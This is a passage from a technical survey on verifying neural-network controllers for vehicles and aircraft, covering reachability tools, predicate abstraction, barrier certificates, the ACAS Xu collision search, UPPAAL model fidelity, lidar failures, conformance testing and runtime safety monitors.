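Sasaki and colleagues report that simulated runs of the docking task look stable but the enclosure "explodes". They attribute this to the requirement, which compares the craft's speed with its distance from the other craft. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the requirement is nonlinear in the position and velocity coordinates that the tools track. JuliaReach could prove the requirement after halving the range of starting speeds. Only CORA proved anything about the competition's pole-balancing task, and only after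 shrinking the starting range of each of the four variables to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original starting region.

In another task, a system called VerticalCAS tells a pilot to climb or descend to avoid a second aircraft. The controller must be safe for every acceleration the pilot may choose in response, but the tools simplified this by assuming a fixed rule for the choice. When the pilot's aircraft is initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but both found a violation if the pilot always picks the one that brings the two aircraft closer together. A check in UPPAAL would treat the pilot's choice as uncontrollable and reject this controller.

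All the networks in the competition have fewer than about 1,000 neurons, at most five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs. Networks that process camera images are far larger. The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several of them.

### Grouping states with predicates

Predicate abstraction works on models with whole-number variables, like the lorry example, and can check runs of any length. A predicate is a simple condition such as "speed is at least 3" or "at most 6 cells are free". States that agree on every predicate form one group. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, use a solver to find which groups can follow which. If the solver finds a state in group A where the network chooses an action that leads to a state in group B, the method draws an arrow from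 A to B.

If no chain of arrows leads from a starting group to an unsafe one, the network is safe for runs of any length from those starting states. Each question to the solver involves only one decision, so it contains one copy of the network. Searching directly for a 20-step crash would require 20 linked copies.

A chain of arrows to a crash may be a false alarm. Suppose one group contains all states with speed 4 and between 6 and 10 free cells. The network keeps its speed at 10 free cells but brakes at 6. The abstraction contains a "keep speed" arrow out of the whole group, and another arrow from the next group may lead to a crash. When the method traces this chain with real states, it reaches 6 free cells, where the network brakes. It then adds a predicate that separates the two states, such as "fewer than 10 cells are free", and repeats the check. Vinzent and colleagues prove that this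 refinement eventually gives the right answer.

Using too few predicates makes each group large and the solver's queries slow, while using too many produces a very large number of groups. In the experiments, this method was nevertheless the only one that proved any networks safe. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv was sometimes better at finding unsafe runs but completed no safety proofs. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extended the approach to probabilistic models.

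### Checking a decision tree instead

Engineers can also distill the network into a decision tree, which avoids working with the network's formula. As *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes, the trained network first produces many states, each paired with the action it chooses there. A learning program fits a tree to these examples, and pruning then makes it smaller. Pruning can change the tree's decisions, so the check has to come afterwards.

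*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses the model checker PRISM to verify decision trees distilled from neural networks, so the proof covers the trees and not the networks. The trees agreed with the original networks 97.9% of the time, and simulations of the networks gave results within 0.6 percentage points of the verified ones. This is encouraging, but it is statistical evidence rather than a proof about the networks. If each decision independently has a 2.1% chance of differing, a run of 20 decisions has about a 35% chance of containing at least one that the proof does not cover.

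The obvious solution is to control the vehicle with the tree instead of the network. The proof then applies to the controller in use, and ordinary tests will show any loss in driving quality. König and colleagues avoid the problem by training trees from the start.

### Certificates

Another way to prove safety for all time is to find a barrier function $B$, which assigns a number to each state of the car. $B$ must be at most zero in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe state, and no step of the controlled car may take $B$ from at most zero to above zero. The car can then never reach an unsafe state.

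In the lane example, $B(x) = |x| - 0.2$ meets all three conditions. It is at most zero at the start, it is positive when the car leaves the lane, and a car within 0.2 metres of the middle is still within 0.2 metres after the next step. The verifier only has to check single steps, so no enclosure can grow over time.

Like a shield, a barrier function does not guarantee that the car will reach its target. To guarantee this, engineers can use a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and keeps falling towards zero as the car moves. In the example without approximation errors, $|x|$ halves in every step, so after five steps the car is less than 1 centimetre from the middle.

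For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate. Training tests the conditions only at sampled states, so the trained network may violate them elsewhere. A verifier must confirm the conditions over the whole region before the certificate proves anything, and to do so it has to analyze this second network together with the equations of motion.

Manganaris and colleagues count it as an advantage that certificate methods need no explicit model of the system. But Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that neural certificates and related methods either need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. Both are partly right, because a certificate can be trained from recorded trajectories alone, but proving that no step crosses the certificate's boundary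 requires knowing where every step can lead.

### Aircraft that turned back into danger

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows what one-step checks can miss. Every second it gives one of five instructions: a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. It originally chose these from a very large table of scores, which researchers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. These networks became a standard test for verifiers, but the properties checked are mostly one-step, such as whether the system orders a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

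Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked whether the aircraft avoid each other. To make the task as easy as possible for the system, they assumed that its sensors were perfect, that the aircraft followed every instruction immediately, and that the other aircraft (the intruder) flew straight ahead at constant speed.

They worked backwards from the collisions. First they divided all states in which the aircraft are dangerously close, less than 500 feet apart horizontally and at the same height, into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept only the states in which the networks would have given the instruction needed to reach that piece. They repeated this until no states were left or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, the distance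 at which encounters begin.

To test the instructions, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. This turns each network into a large lookup table, so the program only has to run it on a finite list of inputs, whatever the network's size or structure. A collision in the rounded system might not occur in the original, so they replayed each collision with the original networks. If it disappeared, they repeated the search with finer rounding.

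The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the slower aircraft was already moving out of its path, but the system instructed the slower aircraft to turn back into that path. In another, the instruction switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as very different inputs.

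Bak and Tran compared the backward search with random simulation, using 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft flew at the same height, but 0.07 when their heights were converging, so most converging-height batches contained none. In the simulated collisions with converging heights, the aircraft with the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

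The networks were an early prototype, so the result does not apply to later versions of ACAS Xu. The prototype could still have been useful, because developers judged it by whether it reduced the total number of collisions, and a system can do that even if it causes some that would not otherwise have happened.

When Bak and Tran limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the rounded system avoids every collision at the one-second intervals they checked. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, which receive unrounded inputs. But engineers could build the same rounding into the aircraft, so that it flies with the controller the proof covers. Bak and Tran expect the rounding to make the advice slightly less precise.

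## Does a pass on the model hold for a real vehicle?

A pass in UPPAAL applies to a timed game in which cars have whole-number positions that change once per period. Engineers can build rounding into an aircraft's software, but they can't build it into tyres, brakes or other drivers, so whether the pass holds on the road depends on how closely the game matches real driving.

### From a traffic scenario to a timed game

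CommonRoad stores each traffic scenario in a file. Gu and colleagues wrote a converter that copies the file's lanes, stationary obstacles and goal region into the UPPAAL model as constants, which don't increase the number of states. It turns the car and the moving vehicles into automata. All ten converted scenarios in their experiments passed UPPAAL's syntax check, but that check can't detect a misplaced lane boundary. A better test is to check UPPAAL's simulated trajectories in CommonRoad, which has its own program for detecting collisions and departures from the road.

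CommonRoad can describe a moving vehicle by a fixed trajectory, by the set of places it might occupy, or by probabilities. Gu's 2024 models use fixed trajectories, on which the vehicle's speed and heading jump to new values at each waypoint. The environment's behaviour is therefore almost entirely fixed in advance. If the trajectory has an oncoming vehicle driving at 12 metres per second, the check does not cover the same vehicle driving at 13.

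A vehicle on a fixed trajectory also doesn't react to the car. If the car waits at the intersection, the vehicle behind may drive into it, and the safety query fails even though a real driver would have braked. Fixed trajectories can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed dangers.

Engineers can let the environment choose each vehicle's speed, but this makes the search much larger. In one of the Mälardalen group's earlier studies, a model with a single obstacle that always moved at top speed had about 550,000 states. With three possible speeds, the number rose to 12.3 million, even though the journey was shorter.

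CommonUppRoad's models also assume that the car perceives its surroundings without errors. Gu and colleagues note that UPPAAL can model random or arbitrary perception errors, but they leave this to future work.

### Replacing smooth motion with whole numbers

A real car's position, speed and heading change smoothly, as described by differential equations. UPPAAL can simulate these equations with hybrid clocks, variables whose rates of change can follow any such equation. But a hybrid clock cannot appear in the conditions that control the model's behaviour, and the exhaustive search ignores it, so the search could not find a collision if the car's position existed only as a hybrid clock.

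No other model checker could fully solve this problem either. A hybrid system combines smooth motion with sudden switches, and no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it ever reaches a bad state, because a hybrid system can imitate a computer. A continuous variable with the value $1/2^n$ can store the number $n$, so halving the variable adds one to the number and doubling it subtracts one. Two such counters and a list of instructions are enough to run any computer program. An algorithm that could always decide whether a hybrid system reaches a given state could therefore decide whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Tools can still solve many particular cases, for instance by computing a region that contains every possible motion.

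In *Towards a Two-layer Framework for Verifying Autonomous Vehicles*, Gu, Marinescu and colleagues dealt with this by using two models of an autonomous wheel loader. The route-planning model was a grid simple enough to check exhaustively. The other model included the vehicle's smooth motion, so they could only estimate probabilities from simulations.

Gu's 2024 models combine the two by keeping two copies of the car's state. One copy consists of hybrid clocks, and the other of scaled integers, such as 21200 for 2.12 at a scale of $10^{-4}$. The exhaustive search uses the integers. At the end of each sensing period, a function converts them to decimals, follows the equations of motion in small steps of length $\delta$, and converts the results back. In each step it updates the acceleration and heading first, and then

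$$v \leftarrow v + a\,\delta, \qquad x \leftarrow x + v\cos(\theta)\,\delta, \qquad y \leftarrow y + v\sin(\theta)\,\delta$$

where $v$ is the speed, $a$ the acceleration, $\theta$ the heading, and $x$ and $y$ the position.

For example, a car that starts at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared travels 11 metres in one second. If the function covers that second in a single step, it raises the speed to 12 metres per second and then moves the car 12 metres. With ten steps, it moves the car 11.1 metres.

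The conversion back to integers causes a second error. Suppose the integers keep only one digit after the decimal point, the sensors take a reading every 0.1 seconds, and the car is moving at 0.4 metres per second. The car moves 0.04 metres between readings, which the function rounds to zero when it converts the position back. The modelled car therefore never moves, even though the real car would eventually enter the intersection.

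The equations also simplify the car. They leave out tyre grip, and the change in heading doesn't depend on speed, so a stationary car can turn on the spot unless other rules in the model prevent it.

### A collision between two readings

UPPAAL evaluates `collide()` only when the sensors take a reading, so it can miss a collision that begins and ends between two readings. Suppose the car has stopped across the oncoming lane, and a vehicle is approaching at 20 metres per second. The sensors take one reading per second, and `collide()` reports a collision if the centres of the two vehicles are less than 5 metres apart. The vehicle is 9 metres short of the car at one reading and 11 metres past it at the next. Both distances are greater than 5 metres, so the safety query passes even though the vehicle has driven through the car.

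A larger margin solves this. Every moment lies within half a period of some reading. In half a period of length $P/2$, two vehicles with top speeds $v_1$ and $v_2$ can get closer by at most $(v_1+v_2)P/2$. If a collision means a distance below $d$, it is therefore enough for every reading to show a distance of at least

$$D = d + \tfrac{1}{2}(v_1+v_2)P$$

In the example, $D$ is 15 metres, so the reading at 9 metres would have counted as a collision. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, a $D$ of 6 metres is enough. This rules out fewer safe manoeuvres, but the checker has to explore ten times as many updates.

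### How precision and timing changed the result

Gu tested how numerical precision and the sensing period affected a left turn. The first version deliberately used integers with only one decimal digit and a sensing period of two time units. UPPAAL computed a shield by exhaustive search, then simulated 100 runs under it. In some runs, the car came closer to an obstacle than Gu's safety threshold. This also happened in a second setting. With better precision and a shorter sensing period, all 100 runs stayed above the threshold, so Gu used those values for the later experiments.

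This threshold was three times the distance that counts as a collision, so the simulations showed close approaches, not necessarily crashes. The query behind the shield forbids collisions, so if `collide()` used the smaller distance, even a shield from a perfect model could have let the car come within the larger one. This possibility weakens the experiment as evidence of a mismatch. The 100 good runs are limited evidence for the final settings, since by the rule from earlier they only put the rate of close approaches below about 3%.

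Another of Gu's queries measures the mismatch directly:

```
Pr[<=MAXT](<> fabs(cv - i2d(iv)) > THD)
```

Here `cv` is a hybrid clock, such as the car's exact position, and `iv` is its integer copy. `i2d` converts the integer to a decimal, and `fabs` gives the size of the difference. UPPAAL estimates the probability that the two ever differ by more than the threshold `THD`. Gu recommends running this query before the exhaustive ones, because a path that is safe with integer values may not be safe when the car moves continuously. But both variables belong to the model, so the query can't detect an error in the equations they share.

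### A safety zone around the planned path

Finer settings bring the two copies closer, but this doesn't prove that a pass for one holds for the other. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues aimed for such a proof in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models* (2021).

One method starts from a planned path made of straight segments. A real vehicle can't follow this path exactly because it can't change direction instantly at a corner. But if its tracking error has a Lyapunov function, the vehicle stays within a known distance of the path. The obstacles may also deviate from their straight paths by a limited distance. Let $L$ be the sum of the two distances. The checker then only needs to follow a point along the planned path and treat any obstacle within $L$ of it as a collision. This over-approximates the vehicle's motion because the zone around the path contains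 every position the vehicle can reach.

The result carries over to the smoothly moving vehicle under these conditions:

- The planned path stays more than $L$ away from all static obstacles, and the part of it near the vehicle's current position stays more than $L$ away from moving ones at every reading.
- The path ends at a point in the goal region that is at least $L$ from the region's edge.
- The time between readings is at most $L/V$, where $V$ is the top speed of the moving obstacles.

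If $L$ is 1 metre and obstacles move at up to 10 metres per second, the model needs a reading at least every 0.1 seconds. Gu and colleagues argue that an obstacle more than $L$ from the path at two consecutive readings can't have come closer in between. To do so, it would have to cross the path and therefore travel more than $L$, which it can't do in 0.1 seconds even at top speed.

This argument misses one case, where an obstacle cuts past the outside of a bend. The obstacle can be just over 1 metre from the corner at both readings but only about 0.87 metres away in between, without crossing the path. A simple fix is to add half the distance an obstacle can travel between readings, here 0.5 metres, to the required clearance.

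The implication works only in one direction. If the model fails, the real vehicle may still be safe, because an obstacle can enter the zone without touching the vehicle. A pass covers only obstacles that keep their direction for a set number of periods and never appear too close for the vehicle to avoid. Someone who steps out from behind a parked lorry may break both assumptions.

Gu and colleagues used the method on a hand-written collision-avoidance algorithm, which steers the vehicle with simulated magnetic forces. The algorithm at first failed in every scenario. In one counterexample, the forces pulled the vehicle towards a slower obstacle. In another, an obstacle came straight at the vehicle, which backed away, turned round and met the obstacle again. This repeated until the vehicle reached the edge of the map, where the obstacle hit it.

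After repairs, the algorithm passed all the scenarios with one moving obstacle. With two obstacles, it still failed the collision check, but it passed the goal check because vehicles in the model can continue after a crash.

### A racing car in a real hallway

Few studies have compared a proof with runs of the physical vehicle. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, did so with a small racing car that had to take a right-angled turn in a hallway. A neural network steered the car using only lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. The researchers trained twelve networks with 21 lidar rays each, six with the algorithm DDPG and six with the newer TD3.

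Their model was more realistic than Gu's in one respect, because the car's turning rate depended on its speed. They assumed constant throttle, no sideways slip and lidar rays that always return the correct distance to the wall. The car had to stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds, starting from any position in a 20-centimetre range.

The verifier proved this for seven of the twelve networks. It ran out of time on four others and crashed on one, so it did not show that any of them was unsafe. Ivanov and colleagues then drove the real car ten times with each network in the hallway as it was, and ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered. They counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is less strict than the requirement in the proof. Added up by training algorithm and verdict, the results were:

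| Training | Verdict | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Proved | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | Not proved | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3 | Proved | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | Not proved | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

One of the verified networks hit a wall in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway because the lidar readings broke an assumption of the proof. When a lidar ray hits a reflective surface, it may bounce away, and the sensor then reports nothing in that direction.

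With the reflective surfaces covered, the networks with proofs drove safely in 91% of runs and the others in 90%. This small difference doesn't quite support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that the proofs correlate strongly with safe driving when the surroundings match the model. The runs do suggest that the model was fairly accurate without reflections, though lidar faults still caused crashes.

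The difficulty of verifying a network was a better guide to how often it crashed than whether it passed. The verifier had to split the range of starting positions into pieces, and it needed smaller pieces for networks that reacted strongly to small changes in their inputs. The five proved TD3 networks needed pieces of 0.5 centimetres, while the two proved DDPG networks, which crashed often, needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres. With only seven networks and two training algorithms, this may be partly a coincidence.

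The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five lidar rays near the turn. With those rays missing, one of the verified DDPG networks was safe in 24% of runs, while two verified TD3 networks were safe in 75% and 83%. The researchers tried to train a network that could cope with the missing rays, but could not do so with the algorithms they had.

### Measuring whether a model fits the vehicle

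Conformance testing compares a model's behaviour with measurements from the real system. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a strict version called reachset conformance. Let $Y_k$ be the set of outputs, such as positions or braking forces, that a system can produce at step $k$. The model conforms if, for the same starting state and the same inputs,

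$$Y_k(\text{model}) \supseteq Y_k(\text{real system}) \quad \text{for every } k$$

Every output of the real system is also an output of the model, so if the model has no unsafe outputs, neither does the real system. A conventional model that predicts only the most likely output does not provide this guarantee.

Nobody can measure everything a real system might do, so in practice the researchers require only that the model's predicted ranges contain all recorded measurements. They tried this on a car brake with eight tests, each a single braking from the equivalent of 100 kilometres per hour. The disc was cold in some tests and hot in others, and some involved water or corrosion. They allowed for errors in six places in a standard brake model, then used six of the tests to find error ranges that kept the predictions narrow but still contained every measurement. The predicted ranges also contained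 the measurements from the two tests they had held back.

Two successful tests are not much evidence, and the general guarantee is weak for so few tests as well. If engineers fit $n_{\text{params}}$ ranges to $n_m$ tests, the expected probability that the model encloses a new test is at least

$$1 - \frac{n_{\text{params}}}{n_m + 1}$$

With six ranges and six tests, this is 1 − 6/7, or 14%. For 99%, the engineers would need 599 tests. The formula also applies only if the new test is run under the same conditions as the old ones. All eight tests used the same brake command, so they provide no guarantee for gentler braking. Lützow and colleagues say that a useful guarantee would take many more tests with more varied commands.

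A simple driving model leaves out the delay before the brakes respond. In the measurements, the hydraulic unit took 0.14 seconds to respond to a command, and a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels almost 4 metres in that time. A model in which braking starts immediately could therefore pass the safety query even though the real car would stop almost 4 metres too far forward. In a timed game, engineers could include the delay and let the environment choose any braking force within the measured range.

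A software update can also end conformance. When the researchers doubled one setting in the brake's pressure controller, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds into the test the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. They widened the error ranges until the model enclosed the new measurement, instead of starting from scratch. Any driving proof that relied on the old ranges would need to be checked again.

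Lützow and colleagues also prove that connecting conforming models of separate parts, such as a brake's hydraulics and disc friction, produces a conforming model of the whole. If a system has five parts that each come in four versions, engineers need to test 20 parts instead of 1,024 complete systems. The combined model predicts a wider range of behaviour than a model fitted to the whole brake, so it can cause more false alarms.

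Engineers can apply the same idea to a complete vehicle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes comparing recorded runs with traffic rules, physical limits and the assumptions behind a proof. If a run breaks one of these assumptions, engineers can see which part of the model to correct, even if the run ended safely.

### Monitoring the assumptions on the road

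Tests before release can't cover every road, so engineers can also check the assumptions while the car is driving. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, derived monitors for this from a proof about two cars in one lane. The proof holds for any length of drive and allows the other car to accelerate and brake freely within fixed bounds. It assumes that the controlled car reacts at least every $T$ seconds and can always brake with at least a certain force.

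From the proof they derived a formula that tests each action before the car carries it out. Suppose both cars are driving at 30 metres per second. The controlled car can be sure of braking at 5 metres per second squared, and the car in front might brake at 8. Their stopping distances are

$$\frac{30^2}{2\times 5} = 90\text{ m} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{30^2}{2\times 8} = 56.25\text{ m}$$

The controlled car therefore needs 33.75 metres more to stop. Adding 5 metres for the length of a car, the positions of the two cars must be more than 38.75 metres apart even if the controlled car brakes immediately. If $T$ is one second and the network's action keeps the speed constant, the car will travel another 30 metres before its next decision, so the distance must be more than 68.75 metres. If the distance is only 50 metres, the monitor rejects the action and the car brakes instead.

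This monitor keeps the car safe only while the assumptions hold. If the car in front brakes at 10 metres per second squared, 50 metres may no longer be enough. A second monitor can compare what happens on the road with the model and report when the proof no longer applies, but by then it may be too late to avoid a crash.

Prebet and colleagues found that even a simulator can break the assumptions. They used a published driving task whose three actions are described as brake, keep speed and accelerate. In the simulator's default configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. If the car was driving at 10 with a target of 20, braking lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up. A proof about the written description would not have covered any strategy trained in this configuration.

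After a switch to a configuration with direct braking, a newly trained network was still unsafe. A verifier's search for its unsafe decisions led to 538 examples of crashes in the simulator's default traffic.

They also planned to use the monitor for the model to determine when the other monitor applied. But the simulated traffic differed from the model so often that this would have switched the protection off in most situations. So they relaxed the test to check only whether the car was still in a state from which the proof showed it could be kept safe. This made the monitor usable, but it no longer checked whether the other car behaved as the model assumed.

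A monitor also depends on its sensors. One that used the racing car's lidar would have received the same false reading of an open hallway. A second kind of sensor, or a map of the walls, could have revealed the error.

The monitor must also be fast, especially if it checks what might happen next as well. *Runtime Verification under Split Past and Future*, a 2026 paper on monitoring predicted behaviour, notes that an autonomous system may generate thousands of possible futures, each up to 30 seconds long and containing hundreds of states. A monitor then has to check hundreds of thousands of states before the car can act.

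### What to list beside the verdict

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the step from the model to the road as an implication:

$$\text{model meets the requirement} \;\wedge\; \text{assumptions hold} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{vehicle meets the requirement}$$

If an assumption is false, the vehicle may still be safe, but the proof no longer shows it. A safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough to use, therefore has to state the assumptions along with the verification result.

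Published research often leaves out some of these assumptions. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and monitoring. More than half of the labels they assigned concerned the mathematical model, and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception, the part that failed in the racing car. They also found that many safety guarantees hold only from particular starting states.

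For the left turn, a safety case would need at least the following entries. The numbers are examples.

| Assumption | Left turn | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The car starts at the stop line at walking pace | A check before the strategy takes control |
| Other road users | Oncoming vehicles drive at 20 metres per second or less, and none appears within 30 metres | Traffic recordings and a monitor |
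| Motion | The brakes respond within 0.14 seconds and reach at least 5 metres per second squared, even on a wet road | Brake tests, repeated after every change |
| Timing | A new reading arrives every 0.1 seconds, and the car acts on it before the next | Measurements on the car's own computer |
| Sensing | The sensors detect every vehicle within 60 metres and locate it to within 0.3 metres | Tests in rain, in glare and near reflective surfaces |
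| Calculation | The integers keep four decimal digits, and the collision margin covers movement between readings | A calculation and a comparison with smooth simulation |
| Scope | The result covers this intersection and the first ten time units | The model and the exact queries |
| Controller | The car runs the strategy that passed, without later changes | A comparison of the two files |

A separate team can collect this evidence, as in AMLAS-RL, so that the developers don't judge their own assumptions.

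If tests show that an assumption often fails, the engineers should add the failure to the model as an uncontrollable action and repeat the check. Ivanov and colleagues' verifier assumed perfect lidar. If the model had let the environment remove five lidar rays near the turn, the verifier could not have produced a proof for the DDPG network that was safe in 24% of simulated runs and hit a wall in all ten runs in the unchanged hallway.
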